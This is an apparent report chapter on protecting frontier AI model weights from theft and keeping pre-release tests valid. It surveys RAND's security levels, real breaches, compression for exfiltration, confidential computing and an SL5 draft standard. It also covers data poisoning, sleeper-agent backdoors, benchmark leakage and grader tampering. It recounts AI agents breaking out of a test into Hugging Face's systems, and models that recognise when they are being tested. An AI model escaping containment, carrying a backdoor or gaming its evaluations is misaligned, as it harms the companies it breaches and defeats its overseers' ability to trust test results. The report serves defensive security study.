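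RAND researchers marked seven attack vectors as likely to change very quickly: deceiving staff, cracking passwords, and all five that are specific to AI. Language models were already automating deceptive emails tailored to their recipients. The researchers did not mark the discovery of zero-day vulnerabilities, but progress there has since been rapid.

UK AISI has measured how well models can carry out a whole attack, using a simulated network attack with 32 steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May a newer version finished it in 6 of 10. These results add to RAND's analysis, which scored each attack vector in isolation and left out the ability to string them together. If every step were equally hard and independent of the rest, finishing 30% of the time would require a success rate of about 96% per step, and finishing 60% of the time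 would require about 98%.

Ten attempts per version are too few to show how much the newer one had improved. If both versions were equally good, and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded overall, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. The evidence is stronger that a model could complete all 32 steps.

Still, a simulation is an easier target than a well-defended company. Its designers make sure that the attack can be completed, whereas a company may have closed the path the attacker needs. A company also has staff who can notice strange activity, cut off an account and repair the flaw behind it. Unless the designers simulate those people too, a model can make mistakes and set off alarms without consequence. Completing an attack on a network also does not show that the attacker could copy terabytes of weights undetected.

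An incident in July already answers part of this objection. OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials. According to OpenAI, they combined stolen credentials with zero-days. RAND had given amateurs the lowest possible score for finding and using a zero-day.

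This doesn't show that amateurs can now do the same. These agents belonged to a frontier developer, which had far more computing power than a hobbyist could afford. A customer who tried this would first have to get past the product's safeguards. Defenders have AI too, and Hugging Face says it detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own.

AI also helps less with the routes that only states are likely to use. A model might find a flaw in a digital lock, but it cannot supply soldiers, legal cover or an agent with a ten-year career. For now, AI will most likely narrow the differences between OC1, OC2 and OC3 in software attacks and deception, while the gap between OC3 and OC4 stays large.

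### Leaks, thefts and the Fireworks breaches

Few leaks or thefts of model weights are publicly known. Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023 and a Mistral model leaked in 2024, both without a break-in. In each case, the developer had given the weights to outsiders and trusted them to keep the weights private. Meta had been sharing LLaMA with approved researchers, and a copy appeared online within about a week. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

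The *International AI Safety Report* reported no confirmed public case of deliberate theft as of December 2025. The closest incident since then happened in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers.

*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two breaches. Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October, and investigators attributed it to a well-known criminal group that was after money. The group took account and billing information, as well as secrets, which are credentials that let people or programs into other systems. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) adds that the intruders used internal Fireworks credentials, and that the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set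 of accounts.

The second breach began on 23 October at an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. A day later the attackers used the provider to reach those machines and run their own program on them. They gained access to internal data, invoices, payment history, datasets and other AI-related material. An unnamed source cited by Claims Journal said the attackers took tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

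Notion, which makes workplace software, was one of the affected customers. It first heard about the incident on 2 November, nine days after the attackers reached the machines, and learned on 6 November that they might have accessed its customers' data. Notion's users were therefore relying on the security of Notion, Fireworks and Fireworks' cloud provider, though most had probably heard only of Notion.

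The "incomplete models" may literally count as stolen weights, since a partly trained model consists of weights. But Notion used Fireworks to run open-weight models, and if other customers did the same, the incomplete models may well have been adapted versions of models that anyone can download. Nothing public suggests that they included a frontier developer's unreleased weights. The breaches are better evidence of who attacks AI companies and how. A criminal group, which would count as OC3, got into an AI company through misused credentials, and someone else, or perhaps the same group, got in through a supplier.

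Criminals also have a growing reason to try. Fireworks linked its breaches to a wider series of attacks in which hackers take over companies' paid access to AI models and resell it. Greig reports that Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and of up to $1 million in total at some organisations. Thieves don't need the weights to resell access, so this kind of crime could keep rising for a long time without anyone stealing a model.

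The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that models are safe. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing. A thief who wants to keep using a model, or to rob the same company again, has good reason to stay quiet. According to RAND, most of the groups behind long-running, well-resourced intrusions go undiscovered for years. A company that discovers a theft may also prefer not to announce it.

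The lack of known thefts is stronger evidence that no frontier model has been stolen if the likely thieves are criminals than if they are states. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone puts the chance of a theft at 20% before looking at the record. If the likely thieves were criminals who would try to sell the weights or demand a ransom, perhaps 90% of thefts would have come to light by now. Hearing of none would then reduce the chance to 0.02 ÷ 0.82, or about 2%. If the likely thief were a state, and a quarter of such thefts came to light, the chance would fall only to 0.15 ÷ 0.95, or about 16%.

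## What stands between an intruder and the model weights?

Thefts by states rarely become public, so a developer has to decide which attackers to guard its weights against without waiting for a known theft. RAND proposes five security levels, SL1 to SL5. It intends each level to stop attackers with the same number on its scale of operational capacity, along with all weaker attackers. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

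| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures that set it apart | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SL1** | Amateurs | Basic encryption, a second login step, a record of who opened the weights | The model, to almost any professional hacker |
| **SL2** | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted attempt | Weights only on servers, control over every copy, outside experts who test the defences | The model, to insiders and organised criminals |
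| **SL3** | Criminal groups and insiders | Narrow software interfaces instead of direct access, approval by several people | The model, to an intelligence agency's routine operations |
| **SL4** | Routine operations by leading states | Physically separate machines, hardware limits on output, confidential computing | The model, to a state's top-priority operations |
| **SL5** | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection, tamper-resistant modules for models in service | The product, to customers who misuse it |

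RAND words its claims more cautiously at higher security levels. A system at SL1 "can likely thwart" amateurs, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of a leading state's highest-priority operations.

### SL1 and SL2: knowing where the copies are

A company can meet most of SL1's requirements by using a reputable cloud provider and choosing strict settings. Staff log in with a password and a code from a text message or an app, and the company installs software updates within two weeks, or a month in difficult cases. But some copies of the weights may still be stored outside the cloud, and RAND considers SL1 too weak to stop any but the most trivial attackers.

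At SL2, the developer keeps weights off laptops and stores the encryption keys in a separate system. Staff log in with a physical security key, which resists the fake login pages that can capture a texted code.

The most important change at SL2 is control over copies. RAND wants the developer to gather the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, partly because most of the stronger defences depend on it. For example, the developer can't put a narrow interface or an output limit in front of a copy it doesn't know about.

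RAND's detailed rules for SL2 allow researchers to copy the weights to another server, as long as the developer either blocks copies that break its rules or regularly searches the network for them. Staff lose the ability to make a copy for themselves only at SL3.

SL2 also does not account for insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company could implement every SL2 measure properly and still have its model stolen by a disgruntled employee.

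### SL3: using the weights without reading them

Anyone who can read a file can copy it, so at SL3 even trusted staff are not allowed to read the weights directly. RAND suggests three ways for them to keep working without that access.

**Narrow functions.** The server offers only a few operations, which the security team has checked. To serve customers, it needs to accept text and return text. Researchers who fine-tune a model need more, so RAND proposes two operations for them. In one, they send numbers that represent an input and receive the output of the model's final layer. In the other, they send gradients, which show how that output should change, and receive the matching gradients for the input. The calculations that use the weights happen behind the interface.

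Such an interface is easy to get wrong. Even if a function returns only one weight at a time, somebody can run it repeatedly until they have the whole model. RAND gives a similar warning about letting engineers write their own loss function, the formula that scores how wrong a model's answer is. An engineer could write one whose score reveals the weights.

With limited output, researchers can run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, but the server sends very little back. RAND suggests keeping the total sent each year below 1% of the size of the weights, and gives the example of 400 kilobytes an hour. That comes to about 3.5 gigabytes (GB) a year, or 0.35% of a one-terabyte (1,000 GB) model.

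RAND's other example violates RAND's own rule. In that example, perhaps 50 researchers could each take out 1 GB a month, for a total of 600 GB a year, or 60% of the same model. One researcher would need more than 80 years to take out the whole model, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months.

In an isolated room, engineers work freely on a computer with no outside connection, and nobody may bring in or take out a storage device. They can leave only with what they remember or write down. This suits the most flexible research, but it is expensive and hard to extend to many people.

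Much of the popular software for finding faults in models and studying how they work gives users full access to the weights, so it doesn't fit any of these arrangements. A developer that wants to reach SL3 has to replace or rebuild some of its researchers' everyday tools.

RAND also limits access to 100 people for running their own code with limited output, 50 for using the isolated room and 20 for copying the weights. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and an authorised copy of the full weights needs several approvals, including one from a senior executive. An attacker who has bribed or deceived one employee still needs another. This works only if nobody can skip the approval, for example through an emergency override.

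The experts RAND consulted disagreed strongly about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Narrow interfaces make the dispute less important, because they let many people work with a model without being able to copy its weights.

Colleagues are another defence against insiders. In almost 40% of the cases in a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. RAND therefore wants staff to learn what to report and to whom. But in most of the cases nobody noticed anything, so a developer cannot rely on colleagues to spot an insider.

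Finally, SL3 requires two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight. If each layer failed one time in ten, two layers would fail together one time in 100, four one time in 10,000, and eight one time in 100 million. But these figures assume the layers are independent, which is difficult to achieve. Two layers that rely on the same supplier or administrator can fail together.

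### SL4 and SL5: cutting the machines off

A state may have dozens of zero-days, so at SL4 the developer stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware wherever a failure could expose the weights. It puts the weights on physically separate machines with a few defined connections to the outside. Each connection runs through simple, specialised hardware that can pass a request to the model but cannot run other programs.

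Several other SL4 measures guard against a patient attacker. Changes to the interface code have to wait at least 24 hours, so an intruder who has taken over several employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight. The developer vets its investors. It also tests the isolation by running software inside the protected area that keeps trying to reach the internet. About 100 people work on security, and they can overrule product managers and company leaders.

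SL5 goes further by keeping training and much of the research on a network with no outside connection. Armed guards protect the network, and nobody works with the system alone. If staff lose the key to an encrypted copy, that copy is permanently lost, because any procedure for recovering keys would give an attacker another way in. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

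The experts largely agreed on what belongs in SL1 and SL2, but their views on the top levels ranged from thinking that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker to thinking that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. This disagreement is one reason to take seriously RAND's caution that the levels are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". RAND offers them as benchmarks that should inform a security team's decisions without replacing them. Using them as a checklist would also be misleading, because a company that has carried out 90% of the SL4 measures may have left out the most important one.

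### How outbound limits buy time

An outbound limit caps how much data can leave the protected machines, whoever is sending it. Unlike most defences against theft, it doesn't have to recognise an intruder. At SL4 the limit is physical, for example a cable that cannot carry more. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) uses such a limit as a last resort that should still work if every other defence has failed.

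If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes (2,000 GB) and an intruder can get 10 GB a day past the defences, the theft takes 200 days. If the intruder can first compress the weights 16-fold, to 125 GB, it takes 12.5 days.

A faster theft also gives the developer less time to notice. If the developer had a 1% chance of catching the intruder each day, a 200-day theft would succeed 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰) and a 12.5-day theft 88% of the time (0.99¹²·⁵). The 1% is invented, but the gap would be large for many plausible values.

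The 16-fold figure comes from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, January 2026), which examines how small a thief could make a model before sending it out of a data centre. Companies also compress their models, commonly by a factor of two or four, but those versions must run efficiently straight away. A thief can accept a copy that works badly until someone repairs it with more training.

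The researchers compressed two small open-weight models, repaired them and gave them a standard multiple-choice exam. The smaller model has 1.5 billion parameters (roughly, weights), and its accuracy fell by only 1.6%. Repairing it took a billion tokens of training text, about 0.01% of what was used to train the original. The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, received much less repair training. It scored 48.5%, compared with 34% for a leading conventional method and 25% for guessing.

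The 16-fold figure is relative to the uncompressed model, which apparently uses 16 bits per parameter, since Brown and colleagues equate 0.1 bits with 160-fold compression. Their good result for the smaller model used 1.15 bits, which is about 14-fold. If the stolen version already used 4 bits per parameter, shrinking it to 1 bit would make it only four times smaller, and the theft in the example above would take 50 days.

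The study also raises the possibility of 160-fold compression for a model with 70 billion parameters. Its evidence is that the compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals, which is weaker than showing that a repaired model still works. Bigger models seemed easier to compress, so 16-fold is a sensible figure for a developer to plan with, although nobody has publicly demonstrated it on a frontier model.

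Brown and colleagues tested three kinds of defence. A developer can alter the weights to make them harder to compress, keep changing the system so that an intruder has more trouble finding them, or hide a forensic watermark in them that later shows where a stolen copy came from. The researchers found the watermark the most promising because it needed few resources and was fairly hard to remove. But a watermark does not prevent theft, and it helps only if the owner can examine the stolen copy. That might be possible if a criminal sells the weights, but probably not if a state runs them in secret.

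Compression weakens limits on outbound data but doesn't defeat them. For SL4, RAND suggests letting out no more than about 5% of the size of the weights each year, across all network connections combined. For the 2-terabyte model, that is 100 GB a year, so stealing the weights would take 20 years uncompressed, or 15 months if they were compressed 16-fold.

RAND partly anticipated this problem in 2024, when it advised developers to assume that a model's useful size is at most a tenth of its file size. Under that assumption, the limit falls to 10 GB a year, and stealing the compressed model takes 12.5 years.

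The SL5 limit looks oddly loose in comparison. RAND allows up to 50 GB a month to leave the isolated network, enough to move the compressed copy out in two and a half months. A thief could not simply use up this limit, because it includes disks and documents, and several people have to approve whatever leaves. Still, a developer with a model of this size should want a lower limit.

Limits on outbound network traffic depend on the weights being much bigger than anything that legitimately needs to leave, so they may stop working if small models become dangerous. They also don't stop an employee from walking out with the weights on a disk, a case that Brown and colleagues leave out of their calculations. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

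### Confidential computing

Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but an AI chip normally has to decrypt them before it can use them. Someone who controls the machine, such as a cloud provider's administrator or an intruder who has gained the same access, could then read them from its memory.

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The hardware sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, where data in memory stays encrypted or isolated, even from the operating system and the people who run the computer.

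That would achieve little if an attacker could load a program of their own into the protected area. The owner of the weights therefore holds back the decryption key until the hardware has proved what software it is running. This proof, called remote attestation, works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret identity key into each chip.
2. When the chip starts, it records a digital fingerprint of the software it loads.
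3. The chip signs the fingerprints with a protected key and sends them to the system that guards the decryption key.
4. That system checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprints match approved software. Only then does it release the key.

Changing the software changes its fingerprint, so a tampered program does not get the key. For weights, RAND recommends a stricter arrangement, in which the protected area generates the key itself and the key never leaves it. The only code allowed to run there would decrypt the weights, run the model and return its answer. Security staff would examine that code beforehand.

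RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, though it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024. Two years later it was still a goal. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security, and confidential computing ranked fourth in importance. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers. They disclose that several recommendations could benefit the company, but the ones they name concern testing, auditing, standards and investment more than hardware.

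Confidential computing still has serious weaknesses. The most basic is that commercial products do not claim to withstand physical attacks. RAND reported this about AI chips in 2024, and Thiergart and colleagues found the same exclusion in 2026. Manufacturers therefore do not promise to stop a technician who can open the server or a customer who runs the model on its own premises, even though protection from the people who control the machine is much of the reason for using the technology.

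Thiergart and colleagues also object that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area in the computer's main processor to isolate memory and check code. An attacker who breaks that protection may also be able to reach the AI chip's data. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, avoids this by letting the AI chip control its own memory.

An attacker may also be able to leak data by combining operations that are each permitted. Current products have no mechanism to prevent this. Attestation does not help, because it identifies the software but does not show that the software is safe. It also depends on a chip that has not been tampered with, so somebody who altered the chip during manufacture could bypass every protection built on it.

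Confidential computing is still worth having because it should stop many intruders who have taken over a server remotely, and they are far more common than intruders who physically tamper with the hardware. But today's products fall short of what RAND asks for at SL4, so a developer that relies on them also needs guards and locked rooms.

### Why a public service is hard to isolate

Any customer of an AI product could be an attacker. A product with millions of users also has to stay online, so its developer runs many copies of the model and has to repair faults quickly.

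A rough calculation shows that a tight outbound limit is far too low for such a service. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives 10 pages of text a day, at 500 words a page. At six characters a word, that is about 30 kilobytes. The SL4 limit for the 2-terabyte model allows roughly 274 megabytes a day, enough for about 9,000 users. Compressing the text might raise that number a few times over, but not to millions.

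Ten million such users would receive 300 GB a day, so in less than a week the service would send out as much data as the weights contain. Images, speech and video would add far more. A thief could hide stolen data in this traffic, and a limit on outgoing data would not prevent the theft if it were high enough to serve customers.

The developer could spread its customers over many machines and give each machine its own small limit. But each machine would hold a copy of the weights, so an intruder who got into a hundred of them could take a different hundredth from each.

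### A tamper-resistant module for weights

For SL5, RAND proposes a device that does not yet exist, a hardware security module that would hold a model's weights. Existing modules are sealed devices that hold a secret key and use it on request without revealing it. Banks, internet companies and the organisations whose keys underpin the security of websites already use them.

The module would run the model and allow limited fine-tuning, but would have no function for sending the weights out. The hardware would enforce this restriction, so new software could not remove it. A tamper-resistant case would protect against physical attack. RAND expects developers to use such modules for every model in service, whether customers reach it over the internet, staff use it internally or a client runs it on its own site.

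With this approach, a public service would not need to limit how much text it sent to customers, because a thief who controlled the surrounding computers still could not read the weights. RAND considers the approach far more robust than its other proposals and thinks it would suffer less from configuration mistakes and neglected rules.

Model weights are harder to protect in secure modules than a secret key, because a key fits in one device, while a frontier model takes up terabytes and runs on many chips that constantly exchange data. The modules would have to communicate quickly without exposing that data. Developers would also want to copy weights to new modules when demand rises, but a thief could try to abuse any copying function. Fine-tuning is also risky, because the gradients that researchers receive might reveal the weights over time.

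RAND knew of no working version in 2024. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked developing one eighth in importance in 2026.

### The SL5 Standard

Thiergart and colleagues, by contrast, leave out the public service. They wrote their draft, version 0.1 of March 2026, for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that brings together security engineers from AI developers, data-centre operators and government specialists. The network in the draft has no outside connections and no parts that the public can reach. They mainly have in mind a company close to automating its AI research, whose best models may be worth more inside the company than as a product.

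*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a draft "overlay" on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls for federal information systems. It repeats the text of the relevant controls and adds what SL5 requires beyond them, so organisations that already use the catalogue can see what is new. Its web edition, updated in June, lists 43 controls in 10 families. These are only part of what SL5 would need, because the first version focuses on measures that take years to prepare.

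Inside the isolated network, the weights are kept in "weight enclaves", more tightly controlled areas with a hardware limit on outgoing data. Programs must be tested and approved before they run there, and nobody may write and try out code inside the enclave. Experiments that do not need the weights run elsewhere on the network under looser rules. To use less of the outgoing data limit, the enclave can remove a model's long intermediate reasoning and send out only the final answer.

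The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. That is possible only if they start on three things years earlier.

**Buildings.** The protected areas follow US government rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, with shielding against radio signals and interlocking doors that control entry. The areas have no windows unless safety codes require them. A company would struggle to add all this to a data centre that is already running.

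AI chips need their own protected keys, memory isolation and defences against tampering. Engineers have to include these before the design goes to the factory, because software updates cannot add them later. An AI developer must therefore ask for them while the manufacturer is still planning the chip.

**Staff vetting.** The draft divides jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Applicants fill in a form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and those at the two highest levels are also interviewed. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present. Setting this up means vetting existing staff, training investigators and dealing with employment law. A private company cannot check everything that a government can, and according to the draft, private vetting is probably not good enough against a state that trains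 and places its own agents. Government help might require new laws, which could take longer than the construction work.

The draft leaves some large questions open. Each enclave must fit in one building, and any transfer above its outbound limit must travel on encrypted disks, so training one model across several distant sites may be impossible or require a very different method. The network also needs training data from outside, and the authors admit that nobody can yet reliably detect text planted by a sophisticated attacker to corrupt a model. They also treat AI models as possible insiders, but this version contains no measures aimed specifically at them.

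The draft thanks security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic among its contributors, which suggests that people who would have to put it into practice have at least discussed it. The draft states that being named as a contributor does not mean endorsement, and a company whose staff helped write it is not committed to following it.

### Proposals for a national effort

In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-wrote the draft, argued that no company could reach SL5 alone and that it would take cooperation between AI developers, large data-centre companies and the US government. She also thought that government methods would not transfer easily, because security clearances take too long, many of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens, strict separation of information between teams would reduce productivity too much, and most engineers would not agree to move to a data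 centre in the desert. The 2026 draft deals with this last problem by letting offices in places such as San Francisco join the isolated network over encrypted links if they meet the same building rules.

Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, wants the government to take on much of the work. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a two-to-three-year national programme covering hardware, software, staff, buildings and shared security operations. The defence or energy department would start with small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. These sites could also house a model discovered to be dangerous only after training. Full-scale data centres would follow, owned by the government, run in partnership with companies and costing tens of billions of dollars. Every three months, American intelligence and military hackers would test important AI systems by attacking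 them with zero-days, physical break-ins and deception.

Nevo gives two reasons why companies will not pay for enough security themselves. A stolen or sabotaged model could harm the whole country, while its developer would bear only part of the cost. A company that spends heavily on security may also fall behind rivals that do not. Both are sound arguments for some public money, though they do not show that tens of billions is the right amount.

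Nevo defends the cost of the programme on the grounds that the government would develop the tools now and decide later whether anyone has to use them, so AI progress need not slow down in the meantime. This argument is strong for research into tamper-resistant chips, which costs little compared with a data centre and would be useful at lower security levels too. It is weaker for the data centres themselves, because most of the money is spent once they are built, whether or not the models ever become dangerous enough to need them. Starting with the pilot sites would put less money at risk and would also show whether a model can serve outside users at SL5 at all, which Thiergart still considered an open question in 2025.

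## How does security keep the results of tests valid?

Some of the measures that keep a model's weights from leaving the developer's systems, such as having two people approve any change to sensitive code, also keep people from secretly altering the model. Tests before release depend on this protection because a test result describes one version of a model in one configuration, meaning particular weights running with particular instructions, tools, filters and settings. The result supports a release only if nobody secretly altered the model before the test, nobody compromised the test, and the developer releases the version the testers examined.

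### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

A model consists of weights and the code that runs them, and an attacker can tamper with either, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). One familiar attack hides malicious code in a model file so that it runs as soon as an engineer loads the model. Malware scanners can look for this code, but weights are only numbers, so they contain no suspicious command for a scanner to find.

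An attacker may not need access to the developer's machines to alter the weights, because much of the training data comes from public web pages. In data poisoning, an attacker publishes text meant to teach the model something harmful, then waits for the developer to collect it. The attacker often wants to create a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until its input contains a particular trigger. Outside contractors who write examples for post-training could poison the data more directly.

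The "sleeper agents" mentioned earlier had backdoors of this kind. In 2024 the Anthropic researchers who built them tried several kinds of safety training, but none removed the backdoors. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that the trigger could be as ordinary as the current year in the model's instructions. But the Anthropic researchers controlled the training. A stranger who can only publish web pages has much less influence over it, and researchers long assumed that this influence would shrink as training sets grew.

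### How much poison a model needs

One earlier study had assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the training data, which would be 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that a tiny fraction of that was enough to poison a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data.

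Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger, which was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then several hundred random tokens. A model that had learned the backdoor wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

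The researchers got a similar result with fine-tuning. They taught an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. The model still refused when the trigger was absent, and its scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, so a normal test of its safeguards would have found nothing wrong.

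Producing gibberish is fairly harmless behavior, and 13 billion parameters is small by frontier standards. The researchers also did not check whether a backdoor planted in pre-training would survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. According to Anthropic, backdoors that bypass safeguards or corrupt code have proved harder to plant. Anthropic also says an attacker's main difficulty is getting any document into the training data at all, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

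A large training set therefore gives less protection than people had assumed, but nobody has publicly shown that a stranger can plant a useful backdoor in a finished frontier model. An insider who can add files directly to the training data would skip the hardest step.

Having people read samples of the data would not help much. If the average document had 1,000 tokens, the largest models in the study would have trained on 260 million documents, and a random sample of a million would contain about one of the 250 poisoned ones. Software can check every document and should easily catch gibberish, but a well-written page that teaches a model a subtle habit would be much harder to detect.

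### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Testers can only judge behaviour they see. Suppose a trigger is a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 10¹⁵ such sequences, and a tester who tried a million every second would need more than 30 years to try them all.

Real triggers can be easier to hit, because backdoors tolerate some variation. Microsoft found that part of a trigger often works, and in some models a single token from it is enough. But a trigger doesn't have to be a fixed phrase. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that makes a model write negatively about one famous person whenever that person comes up. A tester who doesn't already suspect that name has no unusual word to search for.

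General benchmarks are little help in detecting poisoned models. Across the poisoned models that Hughes and colleagues measured, average accuracy stayed within about 2.5% of that of clean models. The exception was a truthfulness benchmark, where scores shifted by up to 10%. A developer with a clean version for comparison could treat such a shift, if unexplained, as a reason to investigate.

### Searching for a backdoor directly

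In 2020, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began a programme on hidden triggers in AI models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) compares the two main approaches the programme's teams tried. Looking for statistical oddities in the weights was quick and worked best on small models, but the signal was obscured in large ones. Working backwards from a model's behaviour to the trigger was more successful but took far more computing. The report calls the traditional methods obsolete for today's large language models, which accept an enormous range of inputs. Removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model also remains an unsolved problem.

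Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, narrows the search by using what the model has memorized. When given the special markers that normally structure a chat, a poisoned model tends to repeat fragments of the text that poisoned it, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner then checks whether any fragment dominates the model's attention and makes its answers unusually predictable. Microsoft tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same answer. When the backdoor made models write insecure code, which can take many forms, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models tested, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

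A trigger based on a topic may be even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to an obsession with Harry Potter. When the model wrote 512 pieces of text without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and even that one would not have triggered it. The experiment tested the idea of sampling a model's memory, not the complete scanner, but it suggests that developers should not rely on such sampling to reveal a backdoor.

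Hughes and colleagues made about 800 poisoned models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to see how well a tester could find backdoors under realistic conditions. The tester has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but doesn't have the training data or a clean version of the model. In one method, the tester tries about 24,000 single tokens and ranks them by how often they produce the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 setups, but the researchers had added it to the list themselves. A real tester could try every token in the vocabulary, but not every phrase. None of the methods reliably found every backdoor. Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers would depend on the model's understanding of its situation, and they did not test triggers of that kind.

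Detecting a backdoor as it activates looks easier than finding its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple classifiers that used a model's internal activity to predict almost perfectly when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, even when the trigger was unknown. *LLM Forensics* (2026) likewise separated triggered from normal prompts almost perfectly in two small models whose backdoors made them switch language. An attacker who knew about such a classifier might train the backdoor to evade it. The classifier also can't detect the backdoor until somebody supplies the trigger, so it is more promising for monitoring a model in use than for clearing one before release.

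Security can make the search easier. Hughes and colleagues gave their tester no training data because an attacker might have deleted it. Many earlier methods need either trusted data or a clean model for comparison, and a developer that keeps protected copies of its training data and earlier versions of the model can give its testers both.

### Leaked questions and answers

Even if nobody has altered a model, its test results can be wrong if it has already seen the answers. This can happen with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that developers widely used to compare models. Each problem comes from a real fault in public software. The model receives a description of the fault and the code from before the repair, and has to fix the fault. Hidden checks then test whether the fix works. The original repairs are also public, so they can end up in training data.

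OpenAI first became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden checks required a setting that the problem description never mentioned. The model's written reasoning included information about the setting from the software's release notes. On a test of 500 problems, 31 solutions are worth 6.2 percentage points. The best published score had risen by slightly less than that in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

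OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then had another model, GPT-5, question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, trying different approaches over 15 rounds. All three could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its identification number. OpenAI did not say how many problems had leaked, so nobody can simply subtract the effect from old scores.

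The audit also found errors unrelated to leaks. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had serious flaws, such as checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro too and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Keeping a test secret would not have fixed these flaws, and publishing it may have helped people find them.

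The consequences of a leak depend on what the test measures. If a model has seen the answers to a test of dangerous skills, it may look more dangerous than it is, and the developer may add protection it doesn't need. If it has seen the requests in a test of safeguards, it may have learned to refuse those requests and few others, so it looks safer than it is. Leaked material could also help a model recognise that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed.

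OpenAI recommends putting published tests behind a password and marking them with a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the test in their training data and remove it. A canary string works only if every developer filters for it and anyone who copies the questions also copies the string. Tests that experts write privately are safer, but they cost more and are harder for outsiders to check.

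### Graders and logs

A grader is the program, model or person that decides whether an answer passes. Someone who can edit an automatic grader can turn a failure into a pass without changing the model being tested. Even with read-only access, a person can learn which checks an answer must satisfy and write one that passes without doing the task.

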